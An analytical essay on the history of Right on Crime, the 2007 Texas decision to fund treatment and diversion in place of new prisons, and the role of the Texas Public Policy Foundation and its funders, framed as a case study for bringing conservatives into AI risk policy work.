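# Right on Crime's launch at the Texas Public Policy Foundation, and what it offers for recruiting conservatives to AI risk policy

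## What Right on Crime is and the politics it entered

Right on Crime is an American campaign to reduce imprisonment for conservative reasons. It is run by the Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF), a free-market think tank in Austin. TPPF launched it nationally on 15 December 2010 at a press roundtable in the Washington headquarters of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns against taxes. Brooke Rollins and Marc Levin of TPPF convened the roundtable with Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform, David Keene of the American Conservative Union, and Pat Nolan of Justice Fellowship, the policy arm of a Christian prison ministry. By Right on Crime's count, about 45 journalists attended and another 38 people listened by telephone.

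In the announcement, Right on Crime (2010) gave its aims as public safety, smaller government and savings for taxpayers. It also sought to show conservatives that support for such reforms was growing in their own movement. TPPF chose the timing deliberately, as Republicans had just won new majorities in 19 state legislatures. Its media advisory, which a Texas blog posted two days before the event (Grits for Breakfast's *TPPF launches 'Right on Crime' campaign* (2010)), presented criminal justice as an area where hundreds of new lawmakers could make the spending cuts they had promised. Anonymous readers of the blog began arguing at once, and one thought TPPF "hardly conservative when it comes to criminal justice issues", which was the charge the campaign had to overcome.

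The organizers took their case to conservative audiences first. On launch day, Norquist appeared on Fox Business News, Nolan on the Christian Broadcasting Network, and Edwin Meese, attorney general under Ronald Reagan, on a conservative radio show. In the next week, Levin appeared on eight radio programs and stations, half of them in Texas.

Some sources give other founding dates. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *2019 Annual Report* (2020) gives 2007, the year Texas legislators funded treatment programs instead of new prisons. *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration* (2015), by the political scientists Dagan and Teles, dates the Statement of Principles, the short text that the campaign's supporters sign, to 2012, but later gives 2010 for the launch. Records from the time confirm the 2010 date. The advisory of December 2010 already lists Meese and Newt Gingrich, the former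 Speaker of the US House, as signatories, and a writer who attended the event described it a week later in the ACLU's *The New Politics of Criminal Justice Reform* (2010). Ballotpedia's *Right on Crime* is consistent with all of this, dating Levin and TPPF's success in Texas to 2007 and Levin's founding of the campaign to 2010.

### Think tanks in the states

State think tanks study issues such as taxes, schools and courts, publish proposals, and present them to state legislators, who often have little research help of their own. A small group of Texans founded the Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF) in San Antonio in 1989 and modeled it on the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. TPPF first worked on education and limiting lawsuits. By 2009 it also covered taxation, health care, the environment and criminal justice.

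The Texas House of Representatives' *H.R. No. 943* (2009), a resolution for the foundation's twentieth anniversary, credits it with almost 20 employees and contracted experts, a budget of more than $3 million, and the rank of largest state-based think tank in the country. Anniversary resolutions flatter, but the figures give a sense of the foundation's size. The next year, with about twenty people working mostly on other subjects, it launched Right on Crime as a national campaign. TPPF has grown considerably since then, opening a Washington office in 2017 and spending $16.3 million in 2019.

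TPPF also had colleagues in the State Policy Network, an association of free-market think tanks. The network began in 1986 as an informal group that met in Washington, and became an organization in 1992, when there were 12 such think tanks. It now has 64 affiliates covering all 50 states. It gives them training, grants, policy working groups and an annual meeting, but each remains independent. Dagan and Teles's *The Conservative War on Prisons* (Washington Monthly, 2012) cites Wisconsin-style restrictions on public employees' pensions as an idea that passed from member to member. A Texas analyst could therefore tell sympathetic people in other state capitals about results in Texas without building a new organization in each.

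### Tough on crime

Right on Crime set out to change long-standing incarceration policies that Republicans had done much to create. US prisons and jails held 161 of every 100,000 residents in 1972 and 767 in 2007, according to the National Research Council's *Rising Incarceration Rates* (2014).

The U.S. homicide rate nearly doubled between 1964 and 1974, to 9.8 per 100,000. But most other Western countries also saw crime climb from the 1960s and did not respond with markedly harsher laws, so the National Research Council's *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (2014) looks to politics to explain the difference. Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential nominee in 1964, ran on law and order and used racial appeals to win white voters. Richard Nixon's strategists made the appeal indirectly, by talking about crime and disorder where open racism would have cost them votes. President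 Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, had tied crime to poverty, schooling and health, but that approach lost out, partly because liberals never settled on a clear position. Nixon declared a war on drugs in 1971, New York set steep mandatory sentences for drug offenses in 1973, and Reagan escalated the drug war from 1982. By 1997, people convicted of drug offenses made up about a fifth of state prisoners and nearly two-thirds of federal ones.

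American institutions amplified all this. Voters elect most prosecutors and judges, and judges who face competitive elections tend to hand down harsher sentences. Local officials could also demand long prison terms at little cost to their own budgets, because the state government paid for the prisons. This arrangement became important later, when Republicans came to run the state governments.

In the 1980s Democrats joined Republicans in what the National Research Council calls "bidding wars" over criminal penalties. Prisons grew faster under Republican control, especially in the states, but Democratic governors such as Mario Cuomo in New York and Ann Richards in Texas also presided over large increases. During the 1992 presidential campaign Bill Clinton, then governor of Arkansas, flew home for the execution of a brain-damaged man. In 1994 his administration and its allies in Congress passed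 a sweeping crime bill. Joe Biden, then a senator, said the Democrats' goal was to "lock Willie Horton up in jail". Horton was a prisoner whose crimes while on furlough Republicans had used against the Democrats' 1988 presidential candidate.

Conservatives wanted a smaller state while expanding prisons, one of its largest and most coercive arms. Washington Monthly explains that they lived with this conflict for forty years by seeing police and prisons as they saw the military, as institutions whose mission exempted them from the waste and overreach conservatives expected of school districts and welfare offices. A conservative could therefore argue for fewer prisons by applying the usual suspicion of government to them, without adopting a liberal principle.

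### What had changed by the 2000s

By the mid-2000s, asking that question was much less politically dangerous than it had been. Crime had fallen steeply. Security Magazine reported federal figures of roughly 51 violent crimes per 1,000 people in 1994, 25 in 2001 and 15 in 2010.

Public concern fell further. In 1994, an average of 42 percent of Americans named crime as the country's most important problem, the top answer that year, according to Gallup's *More Americans See U.S. Crime Problem as Serious*. From mid-2000 until that survey in 2023, the share never passed 10 percent. In Texas, 35 percent called crime the state's main problem in 1994, and 8 percent did in 2000. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, terrorism replaced crime as the main domestic security worry.

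But public concern did not simply follow the crime rate. The homicide rate was near its peak from 1989 to 1993, yet no more than 9 percent of the public put crime first in any poll from 1989 to January 1993. In January 1994, 37 percent did, according to Texas Politics' *Setting the Agenda*, and Gallup gives 49 percent for the same month. In between, the television networks had more than doubled their crime coverage, from an average of 67 minutes a month to 157. So the calm that reformers enjoyed in the 2000s depended on news coverage as well as on lower crime, and it could have ended without any rise in crime.

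Once Democrats also promised long sentences, the promise no longer won Republicans many votes. Dagan and Teles count this unplanned effect among the reasons a Republican could drop the issue by the late 1990s with little political damage.

Republicans also now had one-party control. In 2002 they won 88 of the 150 seats in the Texas House, and in January 2003 the House elected Tom Craddick its first Republican speaker in 130 years (Texas Politics, *Tom Craddick*). Craddick told the Texas Tribune (2012) that the new majority had responsibilities many Republicans had never experienced. One of these was paying for prisons, which meant that a party that had promised low spending had to fund every new cell, with no Democratic majority to share the blame.

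Republican control also changed how candidates competed. A longtime observer of Texas criminal justice told Washington Monthly that "all the tough guys are Republicans" and had no wish to outdo one another. In a strategy paper after the election, activists who had worked through the ACLU of Texas argued that Republicans now needed ways to stand out from other Republicans, and that criminal justice reform was giving many of them one. The activists had a stake in believing this, but they acted on it by working with the Republican who chaired the House corrections committee. In 2003 the legislature passed a compromise version of the chairman's bill to reduce penalties for drug possession.

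Dagan and Teles add two conditions inside the Republican Party. Younger politicians had not made their names on crime and were more hostile to government spending than their elders, and no powerful group in the party's coalition had a stake in full prisons. In *The Social Construction of Policy Feedback* (2015), they call crime a "groupless" issue. Prosecutors, prison guards' unions and victims' groups all cared about it, but none had the standing in the party that gun owners, Christian conservatives and small business had. Those core groups help one another when a change threatens one of them, but reducing the prison population threatened none of them.

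Dagan and Teles regard these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, because the old picture of police and prison guards as the heroic side of government was still strong and only trusted conservatives could challenge it. Much of their evidence comes from interviews with the reformers, who are likely to rate their own efforts highly. A review in Reason, a libertarian magazine, faults Dagan and Teles for leaving out drug problems in Republican states, where harsh laws that conservatives had aimed at other people were now affecting their own communities. If the reviewer is right, Dagan and Teles give persuasion some credit that belongs to what conservatives saw in their own communities, and a campaign on another subject may not have a similar experience to draw on.

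### Agreement from both ends

Prison reform also needed Democratic votes, and Dagan and Teles call the way it won them "transpartisan." In a bipartisan compromise, established institutions bring the two parties together, and each gives something up to meet near the middle. In a transpartisan agreement, committed people on each side reach the same policy from their own convictions, without having to accept the other side's reasons, and moderates are often the last to sign on. Liberals opposed mass imprisonment because they saw structural racism and private profit in it. Conservatives came to oppose it because they saw it as big government out of control and as a denial that offenders can find redemption.

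An early example was the Prison Rape Elimination Act, which Congress passed unanimously in 2003. Its leading Senate backers were Ted Kennedy, a Massachusetts liberal, and Jeff Sessions, a former federal prosecutor from Alabama and one of the chamber's most conservative members. They backed it without a centrist drafting a compromise for them.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Liberal and conservative backers of the Second Chance Act, a law to help released prisoners return to ordinary life, made an ordinary compromise when they bargained behind the scenes and agreed that it would not mention funding for religious programs. The Council of State Governments, a bipartisan body, did the analysis behind the Texas reforms of 2007, so the political center contributed much of the technical work. The transpartisan account does explain how reformers talked. A conservative legislator who hears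 that a bill is a sensible compromise is in effect being told to give ground, whereas the Right on Crime organizers could present the same bill as conservative policy and leave liberals to make the case to their own side.

Five things made this possible: a policy already carried out in one place that advocates could point to; a host institution whose conservative reputation lent the campaign credibility; a signed statement; a recruiter, Nolan, who knew many of the signatories personally; and money and expertise from foundations that were not conservative. The larger question is whether similar elements could bring right-of-center people into policy work on AI risk.

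AI risk here means the possibility of severe, large-scale harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Policy talent means people who work on policy for a living, such as analysts, legislative staff, officials and advocates, not public figures who lend their names. Dagan and Teles considered how far their account of prison reform might apply to military spending, surveillance and global warming. They did not consider AI, so applying their account to it is an untested inference.

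## The 2007 Texas decision not to build new prisons

In May 2007 the Texas legislature put $241 million into drug treatment, supervision and short-term sanctions, and made building three new prisons a last resort. Right on Crime later used this decision, which began with an order about money, as its demonstration case.

In January 2005 Speaker Tom Craddick made Jerry Madden, a Republican from Collin County, chairman of the House Corrections Committee. Madden, an engineer and insurance salesman, had never worked on criminal justice and asked what Craddick wanted him to do. "Don't build new prisons, they cost too much," Craddick replied, as Madden recalled in *Testimony of Jerry Madden* (2014), a statement to a US House subcommittee.

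The legislature had already tried cutting costs inside the prisons, taking a quarter of a billion dollars out of their budget in 2003, partly by slashing drug treatment and education. In an article quoted by Grits for Breakfast (2005), Madden's Republican predecessor, Ray Allen, warned that the system "cannot be sustained at this level for long."

Madden looked for legislators who understood prisons and found very few. His friends in the Senate all recommended John Whitmire, a Houston Democrat and the dean of that chamber. Madden had never worked on a bill with him. Madden thought the state could avoid building prisons only by releasing people sooner or sending fewer people to prison. He judged that Texans would not accept earlier releases, so the two chairmen started with probation.

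### The vetoed probation bill

A person on probation serves the sentence in the community under supervision. If the person breaks the rules, a judge can revoke probation and order prison. Judges often revoke probation for a "technical violation", such as a missed meeting, an unpaid fee or a failed drug test, without a new conviction.

In June 2005 Governor Rick Perry vetoed Madden's House Bill 2193, which had passed easily. The bill would have cut the initial probation term for many third-degree felonies from ten years to five, though judges could have extended it a year at a time back to ten. It would have required judges to review each eligible case at the halfway point. It would also have required more counties to open drug courts, which steer drug offenders into supervised treatment, once they received money for them.

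The House Research Organization's *Vetoes of Legislation* (2005) gives both sides of the dispute. Perry objected that the shorter probation terms would cover people who had assaulted police officers, kidnapped someone or repeatedly beaten a spouse, and complained that the sponsors had rejected improvements. Madden replied that nobody from the governor's office had raised these objections with the bill's author, and that judges could still have kept such people on probation for ten years. Prosecutors had been the main opponents. According to The Texas Observer (2005), three district attorneys signed the witness list against the bill, though only one prosecutor testified.

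TPPF only partly sided with the reformers. In its *Statement on Governor's Veto of HB2193*, Marc Levin, who had started TPPF's Center for Effective Justice that year, praised the bill's drug courts but said the bill "also had many problems". For example, he said it would have ended some people's probation early even if they had not paid restitution to their victims.

Perry kept $55 million in the budget for probation, about half for officers and half for residential treatment and sanction beds. To get the money for officers, counties had to promise to revoke fewer people's probation, as Grits for Breakfast explained in *Silver linings* (2005). By June 2006, felony revocations were down 7 percent and technical violations nearly 14 percent, according to a Madden press release that Grits for Breakfast reprinted in *House Corrections Committee Chairman Jerry Madden promotes solutions for Texas'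 overincarceration crisis* (2006). The 2007 package therefore had a smaller forerunner that was already having some effect.

Madden later called the veto a good thing because it gave the reformers a year and a half to study the whole system. They set up three working groups. One, which included the governor's staff, the ACLU, TPPF and the Texas Criminal Justice Coalition, an advocacy group, reworked the probation bill to meet Perry's objections. Another checked which existing programs had data showing that they worked. The third, made up of statisticians and budget staff, estimated costs and effects. Ideas went into the bills only if most or all of the participants could support them. The only programs in the final plan that Texas did not already have were alcohol treatment in prison and a small facility in Houston for mothers and infants.

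### The forecast: 14,000 or 17,000

The Legislative Budget Board (LBB), the legislature's nonpartisan budget staff, regularly forecasts how many prisoners Texas will have if its laws stay the same. In January 2007 it forecast 153,849 prisoners for that year and 168,166 for 2012. The state's prisons had a legal operating capacity of 150,834.

Some accounts give this forecast as 14,000 and others as 17,000. The first figure is the growth in the number of prisoners, and the second is the shortage of beds. The Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Recent and Projected Growth of the Texas Prison Population*, a brief for Texas legislators, gives the forecast growth as 14,317 prisoners between 2007 and 2012. Texas was already forecast to be 3,015 over capacity in 2007, so it would be short 17,332 beds in 2012. Later accounts confused growth with shortage. The Justice Center's own 2009 review,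 *Justice Reinvestment in Texas*, describes the 17,000 as growth, and Madden told Congress of 17,770 new prisoners.

The forecast had also changed a good deal in two years. In 2005 the LBB expected Texas to be about 14,000 beds short in 2010. It lowered that to 9,600 in June 2006, then raised it to 11,464 the following January. The forecast was also sensitive to parole decisions. According to Madden's 2006 press release, the LBB estimated that Texas would need no new prisons by 2010 if the parole board raised its approval rate by just two percentage points. The rate was then about 27 percent, down from about 30 percent in 2003 and 2004.

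### Why the prisons were filling, and two ways out

In 2006 Whitmire and Madden asked the Justice Center for help. Its consultant Tony Fabelo ran the Texas project, which the US Justice Department and the Pew Charitable Trusts funded. The project used a method called justice reinvestment, which involves finding out why a state's prison population is growing and then moving money from prisons to cheaper programs that address the cause.

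The Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment State Brief* (2007) identifies three main causes of prison growth. Judges were sending more people from probation to prison, with revocations rising 18 percent between 1997 and 2006 while the number of people on probation fell 3 percent. Treatment was scarce after the 2003 cuts, and more than 2,000 people were waiting for places. The parole board was also releasing fewer people than its guidelines suggested, and might have released another 2,252 people in 2005 if it had followed them.

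The Justice Center's earlier brief had also pointed to growth in felony convictions, which was harder to fix. Convictions in Texas rose by 29 percent between 2000 and 2005, even though the crime rate fell by 1.9 percent. The analysts called this puzzling and suggested that courts might have become faster at processing cases.

On 29 January 2007 Whitmire and Madden held a joint hearing of their committees, where Fabelo presented two alternatives to new prisons. Levin (2007) described both and backed them on behalf of TPPF in *Alternatives to More Prisons Promote Public Safety, Restorative Outcomes, and Fiscal Responsibility*.

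Under the parole scenario, the board would raise its approval rate from 26 to 29 percent, still below the 31 percent in its guidelines, and the state would add a 1,000-bed treatment unit and 150 halfway house beds. Many prisoners had already won parole but could not leave until they finished a treatment program with a long waiting list, so a new unit would free up prison beds quickly. The state would save an estimated $543 million by 2012, not counting the cost of the prisons it would not build.

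The treatment scenario assumed no change in parole and would have added or converted 6,550 beds. Most were for probation and parole violators, including 2,400 in intermediate sanction facilities, secure centers where violators spend a few months instead of going back to prison. The plan would have cost $142.7 million more in the first two years and saved a net $65.1 million by 2012. Changing parole decisions would have saved more than building treatment capacity, but treatment was easier to defend politically.

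Levin's paper put the scenarios in conservative terms. Prison cost the state $49.40 a day per person, and parole cost $3.15. Prisoners owed $2.5 billion in child support that they could not earn in prison, while people on probation paid restitution to victims. Levin wanted to go further than either scenario by restoring near-automatic release for people in prison for drug possession, which would free about 1,500 beds for violent offenders. If the plans failed, Levin proposed renting more county jail beds and lifting the legal caps on private prisons, which few on the left would have chosen.

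In a footnote, Levin also called the LBB forecast "likely overstated". The forecast used data from June 2006, before the new probation money had taken full effect. If Levin was right, Texas faced a smaller crisis than the forecast suggested.

### What the legislature bought

Some Republican leaders were not yet convinced. Lieutenant Governor David Dewhurst said the state needed more prison space for its growing population, in a news story that a prosecutors' forum reposted as *Lt. Gov. for Prisons*. But in February 2007 Perry proposed 1,600 beds, some in a converted youth lockup and the rest possibly for drunk drivers in existing facilities. Grits for Breakfast (2007) described this as basically what Whitmire and Madden had already proposed.

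The final package mixed the two scenarios. It paid for 5,200 program slots and 4,500 diversion beds, which keep people from entering or staying in ordinary prison. The LBB assumed that the extra treatment would let the parole board raise its approval rate from 26 to 28 percent, less than the parole scenario required. Separate bills capped parole officers' caseloads, expanded drug courts and cut the maximum probation term from ten years to five for drug and property offenders, a narrower group than in the 2005 bill. Perry signed these but vetoed Madden's bill to change the probation funding formula, which Madden had called a top priority.

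Accounts of the package usually say that Texas turned down $523 million for new prisons, and the Justice Center's 2009 review adds $184 million for rented jail space. Both claims conflict with the full budget table in the Center's 2007 brief, which compares the prison agency's request for new money in 2008 and 2009 with what the legislature approved.

| New money, 2008–09 | Agency's request | Legislature's budget |
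|---|---|---|
| Probation and parole programs | $28.1m | $129.7m |
| Drug treatment in prison | $20.2m | $44.0m |
| Other programs | $48.4m | $25.8m |
| Other plan costs | –$1.4m | $15.9m |
| **Treatment and diversion, as printed** | **$95.4m** | **$241.0m** |
| Rented beds, after vetoes | $184.5m | $36.8m |
| Interest and repayments on new prisons | $55.8m | $4.9m |
| Other operating costs, after vetoes | $187.4m | $174.0m |
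| **Operating total** | **$523.0m** | **$456.8m** |
| Bonds to build prisons | $377.7m | none unless needed |
| **Total** | **$900.7m** | **$456.8m** |

The $523 million was therefore a request for operating money. It already included the rented beds and $95.4 million for treatment and diversion. Building the prisons would have cost another $377.7 million, funded by bonds.

The well-known savings figure of $443.9 million is the difference between the two amounts in the last line, $900.7 million and $456.8 million. Of this, $377.7 million was borrowing that Texas avoided, and only about $66 million was lower operating spending. The legislature also authorized $233.4 million in bonds for three prisons with 3,990 beds, which the state could build only if the new programs fell short and the LBB judged them necessary. If Texas had built the prisons, the savings would have been $210.6 million.

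The four lines in the legislature's column add up to $215.4 million, which leaves $25.7 million of the $241 million total unexplained. The agency's column adds up correctly. The program amounts in the 2009 review add up to $199.3 million, which is less than $215.4 million mostly because the review's list leaves out the $15.9 million for turning two youth facilities into 1,200 adult prison beds. The review doesn't account for the $25.7 million either.

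The program counts come closer to matching. The beds add up to 4,500, and the slots add up to 5,200 if one leaves out 1,500 places in a mental health program. The $241 million is best read as the total under a budget heading. The agency had requested $95.4 million of that, so the legislature added about $146 million.

### What happened next

The first results looked very good. According to the Justice Center's 2009 review, the prison population grew by 529 between January 2007 and December 2008, compared with a forecast of 5,141. Parole revocations fell from 9,875 in fiscal year 2006 to 7,444 in fiscal year 2008. The LBB now expected no shortage of beds until August 2013, and then a shortage of only 1,293.

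But much of the package was still not in place by January 2009. The state had opened 309 of the 1,400 new beds in intermediate sanction facilities and 704 of the 1,500 in a program that treats people on probation in a secure unit. Across all 4,500 diversion beds, 2,465 were open, or 55 percent. Few companies bid to run the treatment centers, and neighbors opposed the centers. Officials blocked projects in Amarillo and El Paso. In Austin, which many people regarded as friendly to alternatives to prison, the probation department gave up on expanding a counseling center after neighborhood leaders objected.

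The timing also makes it hard to give the package all the credit. The new budget took effect in September 2007, at the start of the 2008 fiscal year. But the parole board's approval rate had already risen from 26.4 to 29.9 percent in fiscal 2007, and it rose only to 30.9 percent in 2008. The prison population had also already stopped growing: it was 155,651 in August 2006 and 155,428 a year later.

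A rough calculation supports this. In 2008 the board released about 2,580 more people than in 2006, and the state sent about 2,430 fewer parolees back to prison. The total, about 5,000 people, is slightly more than the 4,612 by which the prison population was below the forecast. This is only an indication, since it ignores how long each person would have stayed in prison and what changes the forecast already assumed. Revocations of felony probation, the original target, rose from 23,214 to 24,028, although the rate fell slightly because more people were on probation. The 2009 review's summary reports a 4 percent decline in probation revocations, which is consistent with the change in the rate but not in the number of people.

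The reformers had some influence on the parole changes. The head of the parole board had said it was holding people back because treatment programs were full, so promising more places may have encouraged it to approve more releases. Whitmire and Madden had also publicized how far the board was below its guidelines. Intermediate sanction facilities existed before 2007, and the Justice Center credited both the new money for them and changes in how officials responded to violations. Still, on these figures the early gains came mainly from parole decisions, and new treatment beds could have caused only part of them.

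The forecast itself accounts for another part. In 2008 the LBB cut its forecast to growth of only 2,100 prisoners by 2012. It gave four reasons, which TPPF listed in its press release: fewer new felons than expected, a slightly higher parole rate, fewer revocations, and the expected effects of the new programs. TPPF's headline claim was that proposals reflecting its own research had postponed the need for prisons, but the first reason had nothing to do with anyone's proposals.

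No one can divide the credit exactly, and Texas made it harder by not funding adequate studies of the programs' outcomes, as the Justice Center warned in 2009. The evaluators also had ties to the initiative. Fabelo, who had led the analysis, wrote in *Texas Justice Reinvestment* (2010) that the initiative had stabilized the prison population and that other states might do well to be "more like Texas". Madden sat on the Justice Center's board.

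### The claims that traveled

The Texas story had become simpler by the time Right on Crime's people took it to Congress. Madden testified in 2014 that the reforms had saved more than $2 billion in the adult system and that crime was down to 1968 levels. Levin (2015), in *Testimony of Marc Levin*, repeated both points and added that since 2007 the crime rate had fallen by more than 24 percent and the incarceration rate by more than 12 percent.

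The $2 billion was the estimated minimum cost of building all 17,000 beds in the January 2007 forecast. It counts as savings only if the forecast was right and Texas would have built every bed, but the state often rented space and could have released more people at little cost. Earlier estimates were lower. In early 2007 Levin put the savings at $1 billion over ten years, for the 4,000 beds that the agency had requested, and in 2008 TPPF used $1.6 billion. The 2007 budget supports a smaller claim of $443.9 million over two years, mostly in avoided borrowing.

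A state's crime rate alone cannot settle the effect of its prison policy. The fall in Texas crime counts against the fear that diverting people from prison would make the state more dangerous. It does not show that the package made Texas safer, because federal figures from before and after 2007 show crime falling across the country. Levin had used similar reasoning in 2007 to argue that prisons do not explain falling crime, because Florida and New York had raised their incarceration rates less than half as much as Texas over 25 years and had cut crime more.

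Some critics said that Texas had only picked the low-hanging fruit. Madden did not really dispute this, but answered that most states and the federal government had not done even that. The critics' description is fair, since the package dealt mostly with drug offenders, drunk drivers and people who had broken the rules of supervision. But this probably made Texas a more useful example. A cautious conservative legislator elsewhere could see that a state known for being tough on crime had declined to build prisons, had stayed within capacity, and had not seen crime rise. That was enough to show the policy was politically safe, even if nobody had established how much of the result it caused.

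### Prison numbers since then

Texas continued to keep its prison population under control after the first results. By 2014, the parole approval rate had reached 36 percent, by Madden's figures, and the state had closed three prisons. Admissions to prison and related facilities fell from 74,232 in 2011 to 69,066 in 2015, according to slides by the Legislative Budget Board (2016). In early 2017, the board expected the population to stay about 3 percent below capacity until 2022 (*Texas Adult and Juvenile Correctional Population Projections*, 2017).

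The prison population fell much further, for reasons that had little to do with the 2007 decision. The average population dropped from 144,291 in 2019 to 119,149 in 2021, during the pandemic, then rose to 132,412 in 2024. In its *Review of January 2025 Adult Correctional Population Projections* (2025), the Legislative Budget Board forecast 151,454 prisoners in 2030, compared with an operating capacity of 137,428. The gap of about 14,000 is close to the shortage that alarmed legislators in 2007.

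This time the state chose to add beds. By October 2024 the prison agency had reopened 5,388 idle beds and planned to reopen another 5,554. The Legislative Budget Board recommended $235.6 million to keep them running for two years in its *Summary of Budget Recommendations* (2025). By April 2026 operating capacity had risen to 144,657, according to the board's *Adult and Juvenile Correctional Population Projections* (2026). A July 2026 plan would add about 5,600 beds through 14 expansion projects costing around $301 million, according to Lonestar 99.5's *Texas Is Spending More Than $500 Million On Prison Expansion*. That is more beds than the three prisons the legislature decided not to build in 2007 would have had, although the plan includes new housing units at existing prisons.

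When Madden took over the committee, California and the federal government each held more prisoners than Texas. Texas now has the country's largest prison system, according to Nguyen (2026, *Texas appeals order to cool all prisons by end of 2029*), and the state prison agency estimates that cooling it will cost $1.5 billion. The 2007 decision delayed prison construction for almost two decades but did not end the pattern of growth and building that Levin had described that year.

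### Who did the work

Much of the credit belongs to people outside the conservative movement. Whitmire, a Democrat, had the expertise that Madden lacked. The Justice Center did the analysis, and the LBB's estimates gave legislators a reason to trust the plan. The Sunset Advisory Commission, a legislative committee that reviews state agencies, had recommended similar changes in 2006.

Liberal and civil liberties groups had also been pressing for them. After the veto, Ana Yanez Correa of the Texas Criminal Justice Coalition told Madden's committee that Texas could not sustain "a broken probation system", according to a news story that the ACLU of Texas posted on its site. The ACLU joined the working group that rewrote the probation bill.

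TPPF played a real but modest part. In June 2006 it hosted the forum where Madden publicized the LBB's new forecast, and that November it published Levin's proposals on parole. It also sat in the working group alongside the ACLU. When the two scenarios came out, TPPF said they incorporated "many of our recommendations and those of the Sunset Advisory Commission". That is accurate, but it does not show whose recommendations counted. Levin's February 2007 paper came after the hearing, so it could support the scenarios but not shape them. In its brief on the 2007 package, the Justice Center credits Whitmire, Madden, the LBB and the Sunset Commission, and does not mention TPPF.

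TPPF could offer a conservative institution's public approval, which the others could not. Its objections to the 2005 bill probably helped, since a group that had criticized a probation plan from a Democrat and a moderate-sounding Republican could vouch more convincingly for the next one. Madden, Whitmire and the Justice Center had to persuade the legislature, while TPPF gave Republicans an argument they could repeat to their own voters. That contribution is hard to measure, and the package might well have passed without it, given Craddick's instruction and the price of new prisons.

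*Governing* magazine named Madden and Whitmire together among its public officials of the year in 2010. Madden later became a senior fellow at Right on Crime and traveled to other states to describe what Texas had done.

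## The host think tank, its first donor and outside funders

TPPF could endorse the 2007 package because it had hired its first criminal justice analyst two years earlier. An oilman's gift paid for the position, and the foundation supplied most of what the analyst needed to be heard. By 2010, funders outside the conservative movement were giving much larger sums.

### Tim Dunn's gift

In 2005 Tim Dunn, a Republican donor who ran a Texas oil company, was vice chairman of TPPF's board. Dagan and Teles report that he founded the program at TPPF after Charles Colson's radio broadcasts interested him in prisons. Colson, a former aide to President Nixon, had served seven months in federal prison after the Watergate scandal. He became an evangelical Christian and in 1976 founded Prison Fellowship, the ministry whose policy arm Pat Nolan later led. Colson argued that Christians had to believe criminals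 could find redemption. Because he was strictly conservative on abortion and gay rights, evangelicals could not easily dismiss this as liberalism. He also won over B. Wayne Hughes, a California billionaire who later financed a successful campaign to soften that state's "three strikes" sentencing law.

Dunn also made a political argument in Washington Monthly, saying that criminal justice should "secure liberty and promote justice between people" instead of enforcing the state's power over its citizens.

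His money paid for Marc Levin's post, and TPPF built the Center for Effective Justice around it. In its press release, *TPPF Moves into Criminal Justice Issues*, the foundation said the Center would aim to repair the harm to victims, reduce reoffending and keep down the cost to taxpayers. It also offered the Center's help to legislators, who were then in session. Levin was an Austin attorney who had finished law school in 2002, clerked for a federal appeals judge and worked at the Texas Supreme Court. The announcement stressed his legal training and newspaper articles, not any experience with prisons or sentencing. Dagan and Teles note that none of the movement's leading conservatives began as experts in sentencing policy, and that their main work was choosing issues and presenting them to other conservatives.

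The gift was probably small by the standards of national campaigns. TPPF's total income in 2005 was $1.76 million, according to its annual report, *Step by Step* (2005). Individuals gave $918,285 of that, so if Dunn paid for the post personally that year, his gift was part of that sum. TPPF had 14 staff members, including Levin.

Dunn's seat on the board may have mattered as much as his money, because it gave a new program on an unfashionable subject a sponsor among the foundation's directors. He was still a director in July 2025, twenty years after the Center opened, according to Ballotpedia's *Texas Public Policy Foundation*.

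### What TPPF supplied

TPPF already had an audience among legislators when Levin joined. Its offices were a few blocks from the Capitol, and its staff hand-delivered reports to every legislative office. In 2005, by its own count, it held 173 meetings with legislators and their aides on education and 144 on taxes. More than 500 people attended its conference before the legislative session, almost 300 of them legislators or legislative staff, and Governor Perry gave a keynote speech.

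In its first year the Center published a long report on restorative justice, in which offenders repair the harm they did to victims, and shorter papers on incentives in the justice system and on disciplinary schools. Levin and his colleagues testified to legislative committees 11 times, about a quarter of the foundation's 43 appearances. Their three public discussions, on probation, the spread of criminal law into business regulation, and juvenile justice, drew 250 people in all. Madden, only months into his chairmanship, sat on the probation panel. The Center also worked with the ACLU in Texas and started building a computer model to estimate how reforms would affect crime and imprisonment.

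These are the foundation's own figures, and they measure activity, not influence. TPPF also reported that many of its ideas had gone into legislation that year, but Perry vetoed the session's most important probation bill. The figures do show how quickly Levin got to work. A new advocacy group would have spent its first year finding an office, raising money and getting to know legislators, whereas he could start on the subject immediately.

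The foundation's other work gave the Center a conservative reputation that it could not have earned by writing about prisons. In the same year TPPF opposed new business taxes, campaigned successfully for limits on asbestos lawsuits and defended insurers' use of credit scores to set prices. The Wall Street Journal praised its tax plan in an editorial. The Texas Observer's *The Brains Behind the Curtain* called its outlook "free-market fundamentalism" and described the foundation as a close friend to Perry. Such criticism from a left-leaning magazine would have reassured Republican legislators worried about looking soft on crime.

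Libertarians at the Cato Institute and *Reason*, who lacked that standing, had made similar arguments about the drug war for years, but mainstream conservatives treated them as eccentrics, according to *Washington Monthly*. This comparison is the best evidence that the host mattered, although the libertarians had also faced a harder audience, because crime had fallen by the time TPPF took up the subject.

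TPPF's membership in the State Policy Network then helped Levin reach people outside Texas. He spoke at one of the network's conferences and traveled to Colorado, Ohio and South Carolina to meet colleagues, legislators and commentators. In 2012 he was still the only full-time crime analyst at any of the network's think tanks, so the others called him when the subject came up, and he wrote editorials and policy briefs with them. TPPF's *2010 Annual Summary* (2010) described the foundation as teaching its methods to like-minded groups around the nation.

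The Texas Public Policy Foundation kept growing. It raised more than $5 million in 2013 and had 37 full-time employees by early 2015, according to The Texas Tribune (2015). The left-leaning Center for Public Policy Priorities had 19 employees and about half the money.

### Money from outside the movement

Few conservative donors followed Dunn. Dagan and Teles found that conservative money for prison reform remained scarce even after the Center and Prison Fellowship had established themselves. Two foundations that were not conservative filled much of the gap. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a large centrist foundation, was also paying for technical work on prisons in the states. The Public Welfare Foundation, an openly liberal foundation based in Washington, mostly supported health coverage, workers' rights and criminal justice reform.

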